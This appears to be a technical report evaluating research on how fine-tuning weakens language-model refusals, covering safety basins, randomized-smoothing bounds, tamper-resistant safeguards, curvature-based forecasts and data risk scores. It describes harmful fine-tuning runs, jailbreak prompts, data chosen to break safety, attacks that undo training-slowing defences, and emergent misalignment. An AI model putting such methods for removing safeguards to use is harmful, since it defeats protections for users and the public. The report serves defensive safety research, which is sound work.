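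Fine-tuning directions fall between the two. Chen and colleagues took three fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and measured the model's abilities along the line from the original through each one, at the same distances as for random noise.

Moving the weights in the direction of Qwen's official long-context version was as harmless as moving them in a random direction, and the model kept refusing harmful requests throughout the basin that random noise had revealed. Along the direction from one pass of training on the Alpaca instructions, the basin was narrower and its sides steeper. The last version was trained for only ten steps on harmful requests and learned to begin its answers with "Sure, here is". Along that direction, refusals collapsed quickly, while scores in mathematics, coding and general knowledge held up.

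The contrast was milder for the code with hidden security holes, which took Qwen out of its safety basin but not its capability basin. Refusals still failed much sooner along the direction from this code than along the direction from secure code. Both results fit what Yang and colleagues found in their work on AsFT, where the safe range was short along harmful directions.

A single score from random noise can't distinguish between these directions, although the same Qwen model can look very sturdy or very fragile depending on what someone trains it to do.

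### Why random noise misses dangerous directions

Chen and colleagues put the radius of Qwen2.5-7B's basin at about 251. A random change of this length typically moves each of the model's seven billion weights by about 0.003, since 0.003 × √7,000,000,000 ≈ 251. They then measured how far real training had moved the model's weights.

| Model compared with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Distance |
|---|---|
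| Fine-tuned on harmful requests | 0.071 |
| Fine-tuned on Alpaca, lower learning rate | 0.25 |
| Fine-tuned on Alpaca, higher learning rate | 3.14 |
| Its pretrained base | 26 |
| Official long-context version | 152 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 1,821 |

All but the mathematics model are within the radius, and Chen and colleagues conclude that common fine-tuning stays inside the basin. This isn't reassuring, because the ball of radius 251 around the aligned model also contains unsafe models that random sampling misses. The pretrained base, which had no alignment training, lies only about a tenth of the way to the basin's edge, and the harmful fine-tuning run changed the weights least of all.

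Random changes miss harmful directions because each change spreads its length over billions of directions. The harmful run moved the model 0.071 in one direction, about 24 times the 0.003 that a random change of total length 251 typically moves it along that direction. The chance that a random change of this size would go as far as the harmful run did is less than one in 10¹⁰⁰, so drawing more samples wouldn't help.

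Random sampling also can't rule out harmful directions. Chen and colleagues tested 100,000 random samples and concluded, with 99% confidence, that more than 90% of directions leave Qwen's refusals intact up to a certain noise level. The harmful directions could easily be among the rest, and fine-tuning changes the weights to fit the training data rather than at random. Peng and colleagues had the same problem with random directions when they tried to plot the path of a fine-tuning run. A random direction is almost perpendicular to such a path, so they plotted it along the line between its start and end.

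The basin's width is also uncertain. Chen and colleagues report three different noise levels, 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03 per weight, for what seems to be the same test of Qwen's refusals. The radius would differ by up to a factor of ten depending on which figure is used, but even the smallest basin would contain the harmful run.

Even changes that involve no training can do more harm than random noise. When Liu and colleagues rounded Llama 3's weights to four bits, attack success rose from 10.7% to 21.0%, compared with 16.7% under their strongest noise. Perplexity rose only from 8.3 to 9.0, less than it did under their weakest noise.

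### Noise tolerance in pretrained models

Chen and colleagues also tried to make models more tolerant before fine-tuning. They pretrained small GPT-2 models on the same web text in six ways. Besides ordinary training, they tried two strengths of *sharpness-aware minimization*, which trains a model to withstand damaging changes to its weights, and two strengths of *continuous dropout*, which adds noise to its internal activations. Their own method, GO, adds random noise to the weights at every training step. They then fine-tuned each model and measured how much worse it became at predicting its original training text.

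This experiment comes closer to this report's question than the chat-model experiments do, because it compares several pretrained base models. The table gives each model's loss on the original text, in nats, at the highest noise level and at the longest fine-tuning distance tested. Before any changes, all six models had losses between 3.05 and 3.23.

| Pretraining method | With random noise | Fine-tuned on other web text | Fine-tuned on mathematics |
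|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 7.41 | 8.53 | 7.64 |
| Sharpness-aware, weak | 6.62 | 8.64 | 8.10 |
| Sharpness-aware, strong | 5.01 | 8.26 | 5.88 |
| Continuous dropout, weak | 4.97 | 10.42 | 11.79 |
| Continuous dropout, strong | 3.72 | 7.60 | 7.47 |
| GO | 3.52 | 6.69 | 4.57 |

The model that tolerated noise best also forgot least, but the weak-dropout model tolerated noise much better than the ordinary model and then forgot far more than any of the others. This contradicts the strict correspondence that Chen and colleagues see between noise tolerance and forgetting. Noise tolerance seems to help predict how a base model will respond to fine-tuning, though six small models are too few to show how much.

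They also argue that useful fine-tuning should do less damage than random noise, because it is meant to improve the model. Their measurements don't support this. By the distances in the paper, the fine-tuned models in the table had moved only a hundredth as far as the noisy ones, and most of them were still damaged more. Their theorem about noise tolerance doesn't depend on this argument.

### Jailbreaks that stop working

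Random changes to the weights can also make a model look safer, because jailbreak prompts that work on one set of weights often fail on a slightly altered copy. Peng and colleagues tested Llama 2 and Vicuna using prompts that other researchers had created to attack those models, taken from a public collection called JailbreakBench. Small random changes could lower the attack success rate considerably for both models.

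The Llama 2 result is based on six prompts, the only ones in the collection that had worked on that model. Only four of them worked when Peng and colleagues tried them, so the success rate started at 66.7%, and each prompt that stops working lowers it by almost 17 points. The general finding is still plausible, because the attackers had tuned many of these prompts to one particular model, and even a small change to that model can stop them from working.

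A jailbreak found on the aligned checkpoint may therefore fail on a descendant whose refusals are no stronger. Testing the descendant with known jailbreaks can make it look safer than it is, because an attacker could search for new prompts on the descendant. Peng and colleagues mention randomly altering a model's weights before each answer as a defence, but they point out that attackers could respond by searching for prompts that work on the original and many altered copies at once.

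## What a bound from noise tolerance guarantees

Random noise tests miss the most dangerous directions in weight space, but a theorem can turn their results into a limit on the damage in every direction. Chen and colleagues apply this theorem to language models in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*. The theorem is sound, but for Qwen2.5-7B its guarantee is useful only for very small weight changes. Even their shortest fine-tuning run moved the weights about 18 times as far as this useful range extends.

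### Why the bound needs a budget

No useful bound can cover every possible descendant. Anyone who has a model's weights can train them to match any other model with the same design, including an unsafe one. They could use the distance to the unsafe model's weights as the loss, and the starting model would then have no influence on the result. With enough computing power, they could train an unsafe model from random weights without having one to copy.

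*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), which tries to build safeguards that survive fine-tuning, assumes that attackers won't use a significant fraction of the computing power that pretraining took, because attackers with that much could train their own model without safeguards.

A bound has to assume a limit on how far the weights move, how much of the training data an attacker controls, or how much compute the attacker uses. A limit on distance is the easiest to reason about, but a developer who publishes weights can't enforce it.

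A limit on computing stated in training steps is not very informative unless it also specifies the learning rate. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, retrained versions of Llama-3.1-8B that had lost much of their knowledge of dangerous biology. One version used TAR, the method from *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards*. At a low learning rate, 510 training steps raised its score on a test of that knowledge only from 29% to 31%. At ten times that learning rate, about 66 steps raised it to 64%.

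*Deep Ignorance* (2025) instead filters dangerous material out of the pretraining data, and reports resistance to 10,000 steps of adversarial fine-tuning on 300 million tokens. It also raises the question of whether that is enough, since anyone who can run 100 steps can run a few thousand more at little extra cost. These are test results, so they can't rule out an attack that nobody tried.

### From noise tolerance to a bound

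Let S(θ) be the share of harmful test requests that a model with weights θ refuses, a number between 0 and 1. Now add a separate random number to every weight, drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and call the whole list of random numbers ε. The *smoothed score* is the average over all the noisy copies this could produce:

p(θ) = E[S(θ + ε)]

Here E means the average over ε. The theorem concerns this smoothed score, not S itself.

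Suppose fine-tuning moves the weights from θ₀ to θ₀ + τ, a distance r. The noisy copies of the original model form a cloud centred on θ₀, and those of the descendant form an identical cloud centred on θ₀ + τ. The clouds differ only along the direction of τ, where the copies' positions follow two bell curves of width σ with their centres r apart.

Suppose for simplicity that each copy either refuses everything or complies with everything, and that 90% of the original's copies refuse. The descendant is least safe if the 10% that comply all lie as far as possible in the direction of the move. One tenth of a bell curve lies more than 1.28σ above its centre, so in this worst case every copy more than 1.28σ from the original in that direction complies, and all the others refuse.

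After the move, the line is only 1.28σ − r from the new centre, so more of the descendant's copies are beyond it. For any starting score and any direction, the result is

p(θ₀ + τ) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p(θ₀)) − r/σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1) that lies below z. Φ⁻¹ reverses this, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28.

The technique is called *randomized smoothing*. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proved a tight guarantee of this kind for noise added to a classifier's input, such as an image. "Tight" means that no one can prove a better bound without more information about the model. The worst case is a model that refuses on one side of a flat boundary and complies on the other, which would lose refusals exactly as fast as the formula allows.

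Under a simpler version of the theorem, the smoothed score can fall by at most r/(σ√(2π)), or about 0.4 × r/σ. For r = σ and a starting score of 0.9, this version guarantees a score of at least 0.50, while the full formula guarantees at least 0.61.

### Putting fine-tuning distances into the formula

For Qwen2.5-7B, Chen and colleagues use σ = 0.003 and a smoothed refusal score of at least 0.9 on AdvBench. The table applies the formula to some small distances and then to the distances they measured.

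| Weight change | Distance r | r/σ | Guaranteed smoothed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Same length as σ | 0.003 | 1 | 0.61 |
| Guarantee falls to one half | 0.0038 | 1.28 | 0.50 |
| Twice as long as σ | 0.006 | 2 | 0.24 |
| Ten steps on harmful requests | 0.071 | 24 | practically 0 |
| Every weight moved by one millionth | 0.087 | 29 | practically 0 |
| Alpaca, lower learning rate | 0.25 | 83 | practically 0 |
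| Alpaca, higher learning rate | 3.14 | 1,047 | practically 0 |
| Official long-context version | 152 | 50,687 | practically 0 |

A guaranteed score of 0.61 means that the attack success rate, averaged over noisy copies, is at most 39%. For the harmful run, the guaranteed score is below 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

The bound allows very little movement, as the row for one millionth shows. Qwen2.5-7B has about 7.6 billion weights, and the square root of that is about 87,000, so changing each weight by one millionth moves the model a distance of 0.087. Adam, a standard training algorithm, changes most weights by about the learning rate in its first full step. At a learning rate of one millionth, which is low even for fine-tuning, that single step would make the guarantee worthless.

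The radius of 0.0038 is far smaller than the distance instruction training moved the models Wang measured. Qwen2.5-7B moved a distance of 26, or about 1.5% of the length of its weights by Wang's measurements. That length must therefore be roughly 1,700, so the radius is about 0.0002% of it. Mistral-7B moved the least of Wang's eight instruct models, by 0.6%.

A model can tolerate this much noise and still have a small guaranteed radius because the noise moves it only about 0.003 along any one direction. The total length of the noise is about 262, nearly 70,000 times the distance at which the guarantee falls to one half. The theorem's bound has to allow for the worst possible behavior further along each direction.

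#### Could a better noise test help?

A higher smoothed score extends the guarantee only slowly. If all 100,000 samples in Chen and colleagues' test had been refusals, the same method would have certified a score of about 0.99995. The guarantee would then fall to one half at a distance of 0.012, far short of the harmful run's distance. To guarantee even half of the refusals after that run, the original model's noisy copies would have to fail less than once in 10¹²³ tries, a rate too low to establish by sampling.

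A larger σ helps more, because the radius grows in proportion to it. The highest of the three figures that Chen and colleagues report is σ = 0.03. With that σ and a starting score of 0.9, the guarantee would be 0.14 after the harmful run and still practically zero after either Alpaca run. But 0.03 is hard to reconcile with their other results, in which Qwen's coding score had already fallen to zero at σ = 0.006.

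They expect the guaranteed region to grow with model size until it contains all the changes that fine-tuning needs. So far the growth looks slow, with basin width doubling between Qwen's models of 7 billion and 32 billion weights. If it kept doubling with each similar proportional increase in size, the guarantee would reach one half for a move of 0.071 at around 4 or 5 trillion weights. This is a rough extrapolation from two models. Even at that size, an attacker could still train for more than ten steps.

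### What the guarantee applies to

The guarantee holds only for the smoothed model, so someone has to add fresh noise to the descendant's weights before using the model. People who publish fine-tuned models have little reason to add this noise, and people who want harmful answers have good reason to leave it out.

The theorem guarantees nothing about a descendant run without noise, however close it is to the base model. For example, a descendant's weights could lie in a tiny region where models comply with every harmful request, while all models outside it refuse. Almost all of the descendant's noisy copies would then refuse, so its smoothed score would be close to 1 even though it complies without noise.

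Another theorem from Chen and colleagues bounds how far a single noisy copy's score can fall below the average. It requires a limit on how fast the score can change as the weights change. A refusal count has no such limit because it jumps whenever an answer flips from refusal to compliance, so the theorem guarantees nothing about refusals.

The starting score also comes from a single benchmark, AdvBench, which consists of direct harmful requests. A score of 0.9 on it does not measure resistance to jailbreaks, including those an attacker might later design for a particular descendant. Chen and colleagues try to extend the bound to altered prompts with an analysis they call heuristic. Replacing one token with another has the same effect on the model's first layer as a certain change to that layer's weights, and the formula applies if that change is small enough. Few replacements meet this condition,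 but one that does is replacing "hi" with the same word preceded by a space.

*Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* states in its abstract that "basin size bounds the performance degradation of any fine-tuning, including the adversarial ones". This is true of the smoothed model, because the formula gives a number for every distance. But for every fine-tuned model measured in the paper, the bound guarantees only that the model will refuse at least roughly 0% of harmful requests, which is true of any model.

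The body of the paper qualifies this claim. The conclusion adds "within certain norm constraints", meaning limits on distance. An appendix acknowledges that common fine-tuning falls outside the guaranteed region, which has a radius of 0.01. At that radius, a starting score of 0.9 guarantees a score of only 0.02.

Chen and colleagues reply that ordinary fine-tuning doesn't follow the worst-case direction, so it can usually go much further without doing harm. That is often true, but it is a prediction about typical descendants, and the bound was supposed to cover atypical ones too.

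### Pretraining with noise

A larger σ extends the guarantee. Chen and colleagues try to increase σ with GO, which adds noise to the weights during pretraining. Besides the short runs that compared GO with other methods, they pretrained two GPT-2 models with 127 million weights for 300,000 steps, one normally and the other with noise of σ = 0.01. They then fine-tuned both on Alpaca without noise.

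| | Ordinary pretraining | Pretraining with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on web text before fine-tuning | 2.94 | 2.97 |
| Loss on web text after fine-tuning | 3.49 | 3.37 |
| Accuracy at guessing a passage's last word, before | 32.4% | 32.9% |
| Accuracy at guessing a passage's last word, after | 26.8% | 28.3% |

The noise raised the pretrained model's loss by 0.03 nats but reduced the later rise in loss from 0.55 to 0.40. In the shorter runs, the model pretrained with noise learned the Alpaca data almost as fast as the ordinary one. This is a modest but useful gain for a method that changes only pretraining.

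The theorem doesn't explain the gain. In the shorter runs, fine-tuning moved the weights by 0.6 to 3.9, or 56 to 394 times the σ used in pretraining, and at those distances the guarantee is practically zero. The theorem also requires a score with a fixed minimum and maximum, but language loss has no maximum. Chen and colleagues separately claim that useful fine-tuning does less damage than random noise. The theorem doesn't support that claim, and their own measurements contradict it.

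The tests covered text prediction, common sense, the sentiment of film reviews, working out what a pronoun refers to, and school science, but no safety behaviour. Someone would have to align base models pretrained with and without noise, then fine-tune them again, to find out whether refusals last longer in the ones pretrained with noise.

### Other certificates against weight changes

A *certificate* is a proof that a model keeps some property as long as changes stay within a stated limit. *Certified Neural Network Watermarks with Randomized Smoothing* (Bansal, Chiang and colleagues, 2022) applied smoothing over weights to image classifiers before Chen and colleagues presented it as a new idea for language models. Bansal and colleagues wanted to protect a watermark, a set of unusual images that the owner trains a model to label in a particular way. If a stranger's model gives those images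 the same labels, it is probably a stolen copy.

They trained the watermark into a ResNet-18 network while adding noise with σ up to 1. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, they could guarantee that the smoothed model would still label all the watermark images correctly after any weight change of length 0.6. The guaranteed share of correct labels fell to 93% at length 0.8, 51% at 1.0 and 5% at 1.2. The training lowered the network's ordinary accuracy from 89.3% to 86.0%.

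The radii of 1 and 0.0038 aren't directly comparable because the two networks are so different, so it is fairer to compare each radius with how far fine-tuning moves the same network. One pass through the training data moved the ResNet a distance of 2.9 at a low learning rate and 20 at a rate ten times higher, or about 3 to 20 times the distance at which the guarantee falls to one half. For Qwen, the harmful run and the two Alpaca runs moved 18 to 800 times the corresponding distance. Training with noise probably helped the ResNet, but an attacker could still leave the guaranteed region in less than a third of a pass through the data.

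A radius above 1.8 would be useful, because an owner wants to recognise stolen copies that still work, and ordinary fine-tuning can produce those much further than 1.8 from the original. Bansal and colleagues argue that it would be pointless, because a move of 1.8 in the worst direction makes the classifier no better than chance. In practice, the watermark often survived well beyond its guarantee. On CIFAR-10, it was still perfect after 50 passes of ordinary fine-tuning, although one removal method erased it completely.

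Smoothing also suits watermarks better than refusals, because the owner who checks for a watermark can add noise to the suspect model before testing it. With refusals, the person using the descendant would have to add the noise.

#### Certificates without noise

Weng, Zhao and colleagues, in *Towards Certificated Model Robustness Against Weight Perturbations*, avoid this problem by certifying the ordinary, unsmoothed network. They let every weight in one or more layers change by up to ε and calculate the lowest and highest values each later neuron could produce. If the right answer's lowest possible score is above every other answer's highest possible score, no weight change of up to ε in those layers can alter the network's answer to that input. They then search for the largest ε that meets this condition.

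The method works on simple classifiers, one input at a time, and its ranges widen quickly in larger networks. A neuron adds up its inputs, each multiplied by a weight. With two inputs of size 1, changing each weight by up to 0.1 can shift the sum by 0.2. With 4,096 such inputs, a common width in language models, the shift can reach about 410, and the ranges for every later layer have to include that shift. A language model also writes its answer one token at a time, so a proof about a whole refusal would have to cover many predictions in a row.

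#### A limit on data

In *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024) limit changes to the training data instead of the distance. They assume a known training set and training method, and an attacker who can alter at most n examples. At each training step, they calculate a range for each weight that contains every value the attacker could cause. After the last step, they bound the worst behaviour of any model within those ranges.

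Suppose each training example can push a weight up or down by at most 1 unit, and the training method averages these pushes over 100 examples. Replacing one example changes the average by at most 0.02. At a learning rate of 0.01, that step shifts the weight by at most 0.0002. From the next step on, the pushes from the other examples are uncertain too, because they depend on the weight, so the range of possible values for the weight keeps growing. The final range always contains the true value but may be much too wide.

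This kind of certificate could be useful to a company that fine-tunes models for its customers, as long as the company controls the fine-tuning method and most of the data. It doesn't help a developer who publishes weights, because a stranger can choose every training example.

#### A limit on computing

Rosati and colleagues try to slow harmful fine-tuning with a method called SpecDef. It greatly enlarges parts of some weight matrices and inserts layers that cancel the effect, so the model's answers stay the same. But the loss now rises very steeply in some directions, so ordinary training has to take tiny steps to avoid overshooting. They prove that a developer can make this rise arbitrarily steep.

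The formulas that convert steepness into a number of training steps describe the hardest loss functions of a given steepness, so a particular harmful task could take fewer steps. More seriously, an attacker can undo the change. Rosati and colleagues prove that someone who knows enough about the method can restore fast training by making the model larger, and that the work required grows only in proportion to the model's size. The same limit applies to a broad class of methods that work by slowing training, and they conclude that protection against determined attackers will need a different approach.

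## Forecasting harm from the curvature of the loss

Random noise perturbs every direction in weight space equally, so tests that use it miss the few directions in which changes do the most harm. A developer might do better to find the directions that matter for safety, then estimate how far a given fine-tuning job will push the model along them.

Some evidence suggests that these directions are few. Springer and colleagues cite a pruning experiment in which changing a chosen 3% of a model's weights destroyed its safety, while changing a random 3% made almost no difference. Yet training on something unrelated, such as school mathematics, often damages safety, which should rarely happen if safety depends on so little of the model. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned aligned models that had complied with almost no harmful requests. After only 100 harmless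 examples, the attack success rate rose to as much as 85.7%.

Springer and colleagues proposed in February 2026 that fine-tuning starts in a harmless direction and then bends towards the sensitive ones. They derived a law for how fast safety declines and a score meant to forecast which datasets will damage it.

### The Fisher information matrix

The theory needs a measure of how much a model's answers change when its weights move in a given direction. The *Fisher information matrix*, F, provides one. To estimate it, we let the aligned model answer a set of prompts and calculate, for each answer, how fast its log-probability changes as each weight changes. This gives a list of slopes, v, with one number per weight. F is the average of vvᵀ, so for any weight change Δθ,

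ΔθᵀFΔθ = average of (v·Δθ)².

The curvature of the loss in a given direction is roughly the average squared change in the log-probability of the model's answers when the weights move a small, fixed distance in that direction. Directions with large curvature are called sharp, and those with curvature close to zero are called flat.

Springer and colleagues assume that the aligned checkpoint already gives every ideal answer with exactly the right probability. Safety is then at a peak, where the slope is zero, and the first damage comes from the curvature:

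loss of safety ≈ ½ΔθᵀFΔθ.

The formula is accurate only for small changes. Suppose a model has one weight, w, and refuses with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ). At w = 4.6 it refuses 99% of the time, and F is 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099. If fine-tuning lowers w by 1, the formula gives a loss of 0.005 nats, and the true loss is 0.007. If fine-tuning lowers w by 6, the model refuses only 20% of the time, and the formula gives 0.18 when the true loss is 1.55. The formula is least accurate when a refusal turns into compliance, which is the event a developer most wants to forecast.

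#### How rarely a random update does harm

Suppose a model has a billion weights and 100 sensitive directions. On average, one ten-millionth of a random update's squared length (100 divided by a billion) falls in those directions. An update of length 1 therefore moves the model only about 0.0003 within the sensitive directions.

If F is 1,000 along each of these directions, a step of length 0.1 that lies entirely within their span raises the loss by ½ × 1,000 × 0.1² = 5 nats. A random step of the same length raises it by 0.0000005 nats on average. If fine-tuning on harmless data took random steps, it should therefore be safe. It often isn't, so its updates can't be random with respect to safety.

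### The alignment instability condition

Some fine-tuning jobs push along the sensitive directions from the first step, and there the damage needs no special explanation. Springer and colleagues are interested in jobs that don't. Let g be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the start, H the matrix of that loss's second derivatives, and P the operation that keeps only the part of a vector in the d sensitive directions. Their *alignment instability condition* has three parts:

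- *Low-rank sensitivity:* F is at least λ in each of the d sensitive directions, and its values in all other directions add up to at most a small number, ε.
- *Initial orthogonality:* the first update almost misses the sensitive directions, so ‖Pg‖ ≤ ε.
- *Curvature coupling:* as the model moves, the gradient turns towards the sensitive directions, so ‖F^½PHg‖ ≥ γ, where γ is above zero.

If t is training time (the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps), the model's path early in training is

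θ(t) − θ(0) = −tg + ½t²Hg + smaller terms.

The first term has almost no component in the sensitive directions, but the second has a larger one, so the drift in those directions grows with the square of the training time t. Damage grows with the square of the drift, and therefore with t⁴. Under this fourth-power law, doubling the training time multiplies the loss of safety by 16.

For example, suppose two weights, x and y, start at (0, 0), the fine-tuning loss is −x − 0.1xy, and the safety loss is 400y². The first step changes only x, which doesn't change the safety loss. But as x grows, the fine-tuning loss begins to slope along y.

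| Training time | x | y | Safety loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.0125 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.050 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 2.01 | 0.201 | 16.1 |

### Does the law follow from the conditions?

One of the two gaps in the published proof is in its first theorem, which gives a lower bound on the loss of safety of ½‖F^½PΔθ‖² minus a remainder of order ‖Δθ‖³. Early in training, the distance moved grows in proportion to t, so the bound has the form At⁴ − Ct³. When t is small, the Ct³ term is larger, so the bound is negative and doesn't guarantee any loss of safety. With A = C = 1 and t = 0.1, for example, the bound is 0.0001 − 0.001 = −0.0009. It becomes positive only when t exceeds C/A, but the theorem covers only sufficiently small t.

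The second gap is in the bound on drift, which is ½γt² minus a term proportional to εt and another of order t³. Unless ε is exactly zero, the εt term is the largest at the start. The proof therefore covers only times after "the quadratic term dominates the linear term". But t must also be small enough for the quadratic term to outweigh the cubic one, and the proof doesn't show that any t meets both conditions.

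The appendices don't close either gap. One lets the sensitive directions rotate during training, which subtracts a further ρt² from the drift and adds a requirement that γ exceed ρ, though the bound as written needs γ to exceed 2ρ. Another weakens the assumption that the model starts perfectly aligned but keeps the cubic remainder.

The missing step matters because the three conditions can hold without the damage. In the two-weight example, change the safety loss to 400(y − 0.05x²)². The fine-tuning path and F at the starting point don't change, so all three conditions still hold. But the floor of the safety valley now curves almost exactly as the path does. At t = 1 the safety loss is 0.000006 instead of 1, and at t = 2 it is 0.0016 instead of 16. The extra requirement on rotation excludes this example because the valley floor turns too fast, so the theorem may be repairable. But the paper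 doesn't yet show that damage is what Springer and colleagues call "structurally inevitable".

#### What training runs look like

In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) followed several models through fine-tuning. For each starting model, they found a *danger direction*, the task vector from training it on unsafe answers. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 ordinary Dolly examples and measured how far it moved in that direction.

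Early on, the model moved quickly, by about 6 units, while its safety score fell only from 5 to 4. Later the movement slowed, but the safety score dropped below 1. The fourth-power law also predicts a late collapse, but one caused by drift that speeds up, and here the drift slowed down. This doesn't refute the theory, because a danger direction isn't the same as the sharp directions of F. The result does fit the simpler explanation suggested for the sudden edge of the safety basin, which is that the model keeps refusing until compliance becomes more probable than refusal. The pattern also varies, since Llama-3.1-8B's safety score declined more evenly on Alpaca.

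### The Overlap Score

Springer and colleagues tested their ideas on Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B, both instruction-tuned. They fine-tuned each on seven datasets and calculated an *Overlap Score*, which measures how much of the resulting weight change lies in the sharp directions of F:

Overlap Score = (RΔW)ᵀF(RΔW).

ΔW is the change in one weight matrix. R is a random projection that compresses ΔW to 4,096 numbers, because the full Fisher matrix for even a 2,000-by-2,000 weight matrix would have 16 trillion entries. The Fisher matrix F is estimated from 100 safe answers.

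They then had Gemini 2.5 Flash rate each model's answers to the 520 AdvBench requests, from 1 (harmless) to 5.

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen, full | Llama, full | Qwen, LoRA | Llama, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries (SamSum) | 2.15 | 1.77 | 2.07 | 1.10 |
| 100 random Alpaca examples | 2.92 | 1.76 | 2.68 | 1.31 |
| 100 school mathematics problems | 3.42 | 1.38 | 3.63 | 1.10 |
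| 100 Alpaca examples chosen to break safety | 3.68 | 3.70 | 3.15 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.82 | 3.94 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 | 3.92 | 2.46 |
| Openly harmful answers | 3.98 | 4.51 | 4.55 | 4.89 |

After full fine-tuning, the two kinds of bad advice had Overlap Scores similar to those of the openly harmful data, and the ordinary datasets scored much lower. This is encouraging, because bad advice contains no answers to requests like those in AdvBench. (Its wider effect is a case of *emergent misalignment*, in which narrow training makes a model misbehave broadly.)

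The Overlap Score failed most clearly on the chosen Alpaca examples, which made Llama about as harmful as the bad advice did but didn't stand out from the ordinary datasets in their score. Springer and colleagues suggest that the random projection added noise, or that Alpaca is too varied. The score may also have failed on the mathematics problems, which count as harmless data with low overlap but raised Qwen's harmfulness to 3.42, not far below the 3.78 from risky financial advice.

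With LoRA, the score didn't clearly track harmfulness for either model. Springer and colleagues suspect LoRA creates strong new directions that the original model lacked, which would make F at the starting point a poor guide. This is a serious limitation for developers because so many people use LoRA.

Even where the score works, it supports only part of the theory. The score is the local formula for the loss of safety without the factor of one half, and it contains neither γ nor training time. The experiments compare datasets at fixed training settings, so they don't test the fourth-power law.

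Calculating the score requires fine-tuning the model first, because ΔW is the difference between the weights before and after fine-tuning, although Springer and colleagues describe the score as needing only the dataset and a precomputed F. The score can forecast the result of a safety test before anyone runs it, but anyone who can calculate the score already has the fine-tuned model and could run the test.

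The coupling strength γ would be more useful, because it depends only on the starting model and the dataset. Springer and colleagues say that the second-order calculation currently takes too much compute, but that may be too pessimistic. The vector Hg is the rate at which the gradient changes along its own direction, so comparing two gradients taken a small step apart gives a good estimate of it.

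### Flat models that still break

Guo and colleagues' measurements suggest that curvature alone is a misleading guide to how fragile an aligned checkpoint's safety is. They estimated the Fisher matrix layer by layer from 100 harmful prompts answered with refusals, and compared it with one estimated from 100 science questions. Safety depended on fewer directions, and the largest accounted for 49% of the measured curvature, compared with 27% for science. But alignment training had made the safety curvature about a hundred times smaller in most layers. The aligned model therefore looked flat, but it still lost its refusals after fine-tuning on 100 examples.

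A model may look flat simply because it is confident. In the one-weight example, the slope of the refusal's log-probability is 1 minus the probability of refusing. The squared slope is 0.01 for a model that refuses 90% of the time and 0.0001 for one that refuses 99% of the time. Training a model to refuse 99% of the time instead of 90% therefore reduces its measured curvature a hundredfold, regardless of how easily later training can undo the change.

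After fine-tuning on the 100 harmless examples, the safety curvature in one part of the last layer rose by a factor of 11.2, while the science curvature there rose by a factor of only 1.2. Guo and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning disrupts a late step that turns recognition of a harmful request into a refusal. The rise could also be a symptom, since a model less sure of refusing will have steeper slopes, but that wouldn't explain why the middle layers became even flatter. Their other evidence also supports a late disruption. The fine-tuned model still carried a refusal signal through its layers, but a signal to comply outweighed it, and starting the answer with a fixed refusal phrase cut attack success by 50% without any training.

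### Scoring the training data

Other researchers try to use the fine-tuning examples to forecast damage. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers selected 100 harmless examples whose gradients resembled those of harmful ones. Fine-tuning on them raised the attack success rate above 70%, compared with 13% for 100 random examples.

Wang and colleagues' method, called SQSD, gives every training example a risk score. It needs a danger direction and a *safety direction*, which they found by training the starting model to prefer safe answers. For each example, they calculate the weight change from a single training step and compare its direction with both:

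risk = sum over weight matrices of [cos(ΔW, danger) − cos(ΔW, safety)].

Using cosines removes the effect of the step's length, which would otherwise give short answers misleadingly high scores.

They ranked the examples in a dataset by risk, drew five groups of 1,000 ranging from the riskiest to the safest, and fine-tuned a separate model on each. The table gives attack success rates for Dolly, using a danger direction from BeaverTails.

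| Model | Riskiest group | Second | Third | Fourth | Safest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 71.3% | 29.5% | 10.2% | 7.3% | 2.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.8% | 57.3% | 37.5% | 5.3% | 4.7% |
| Llama-2-7B | 45.3% | 14.7% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 0.4% |

Across three models, two datasets and two danger directions, SQSD ranked all five groups in the correct order of risk in 10 of 12 cases. No rival method did so in more than one of six. SQSD's advantage was smaller when comparing only the riskiest and safest groups, where the average gap was 50 percentage points for SQSD and 44 for a ready-made reward model that rated the safety of each example.

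The scores also carry over between models. Scores from Qwen3-8B ranked the groups correctly for Llama-3.1-8B and for Qwen models with 14 and 32 billion weights, and scores from LoRA did the same for full fine-tuning. Much of the risk therefore seems to come from the data, regardless of the starting model. But the riskiest fifth of Dolly led to attack success rates ranging from 45% to 80%, so a developer can use SQSD to rank datasets but not to predict the attack success rate.

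SQSD also depends on the point in weight space used to calculate the gradients. Wang and colleagues choose points where safety is already changing quickly, including checkpoints partway through a fine-tuning run. When they used a less sensitive point, attack success for the Dolly group ranked riskiest fell from 71% to 38%, so the ranking had missed many of the worst examples.

Other methods need less compute. *GradShield* (2026) compares each example's gradient with the gradient of a safety score, using only the starting model and a single safety prompt. Its error grows with the number of training steps, as we would expect if gradients change direction during training. *DataShield* (2026) measures how far each example shifts the model's activations towards compliance, without using gradients.

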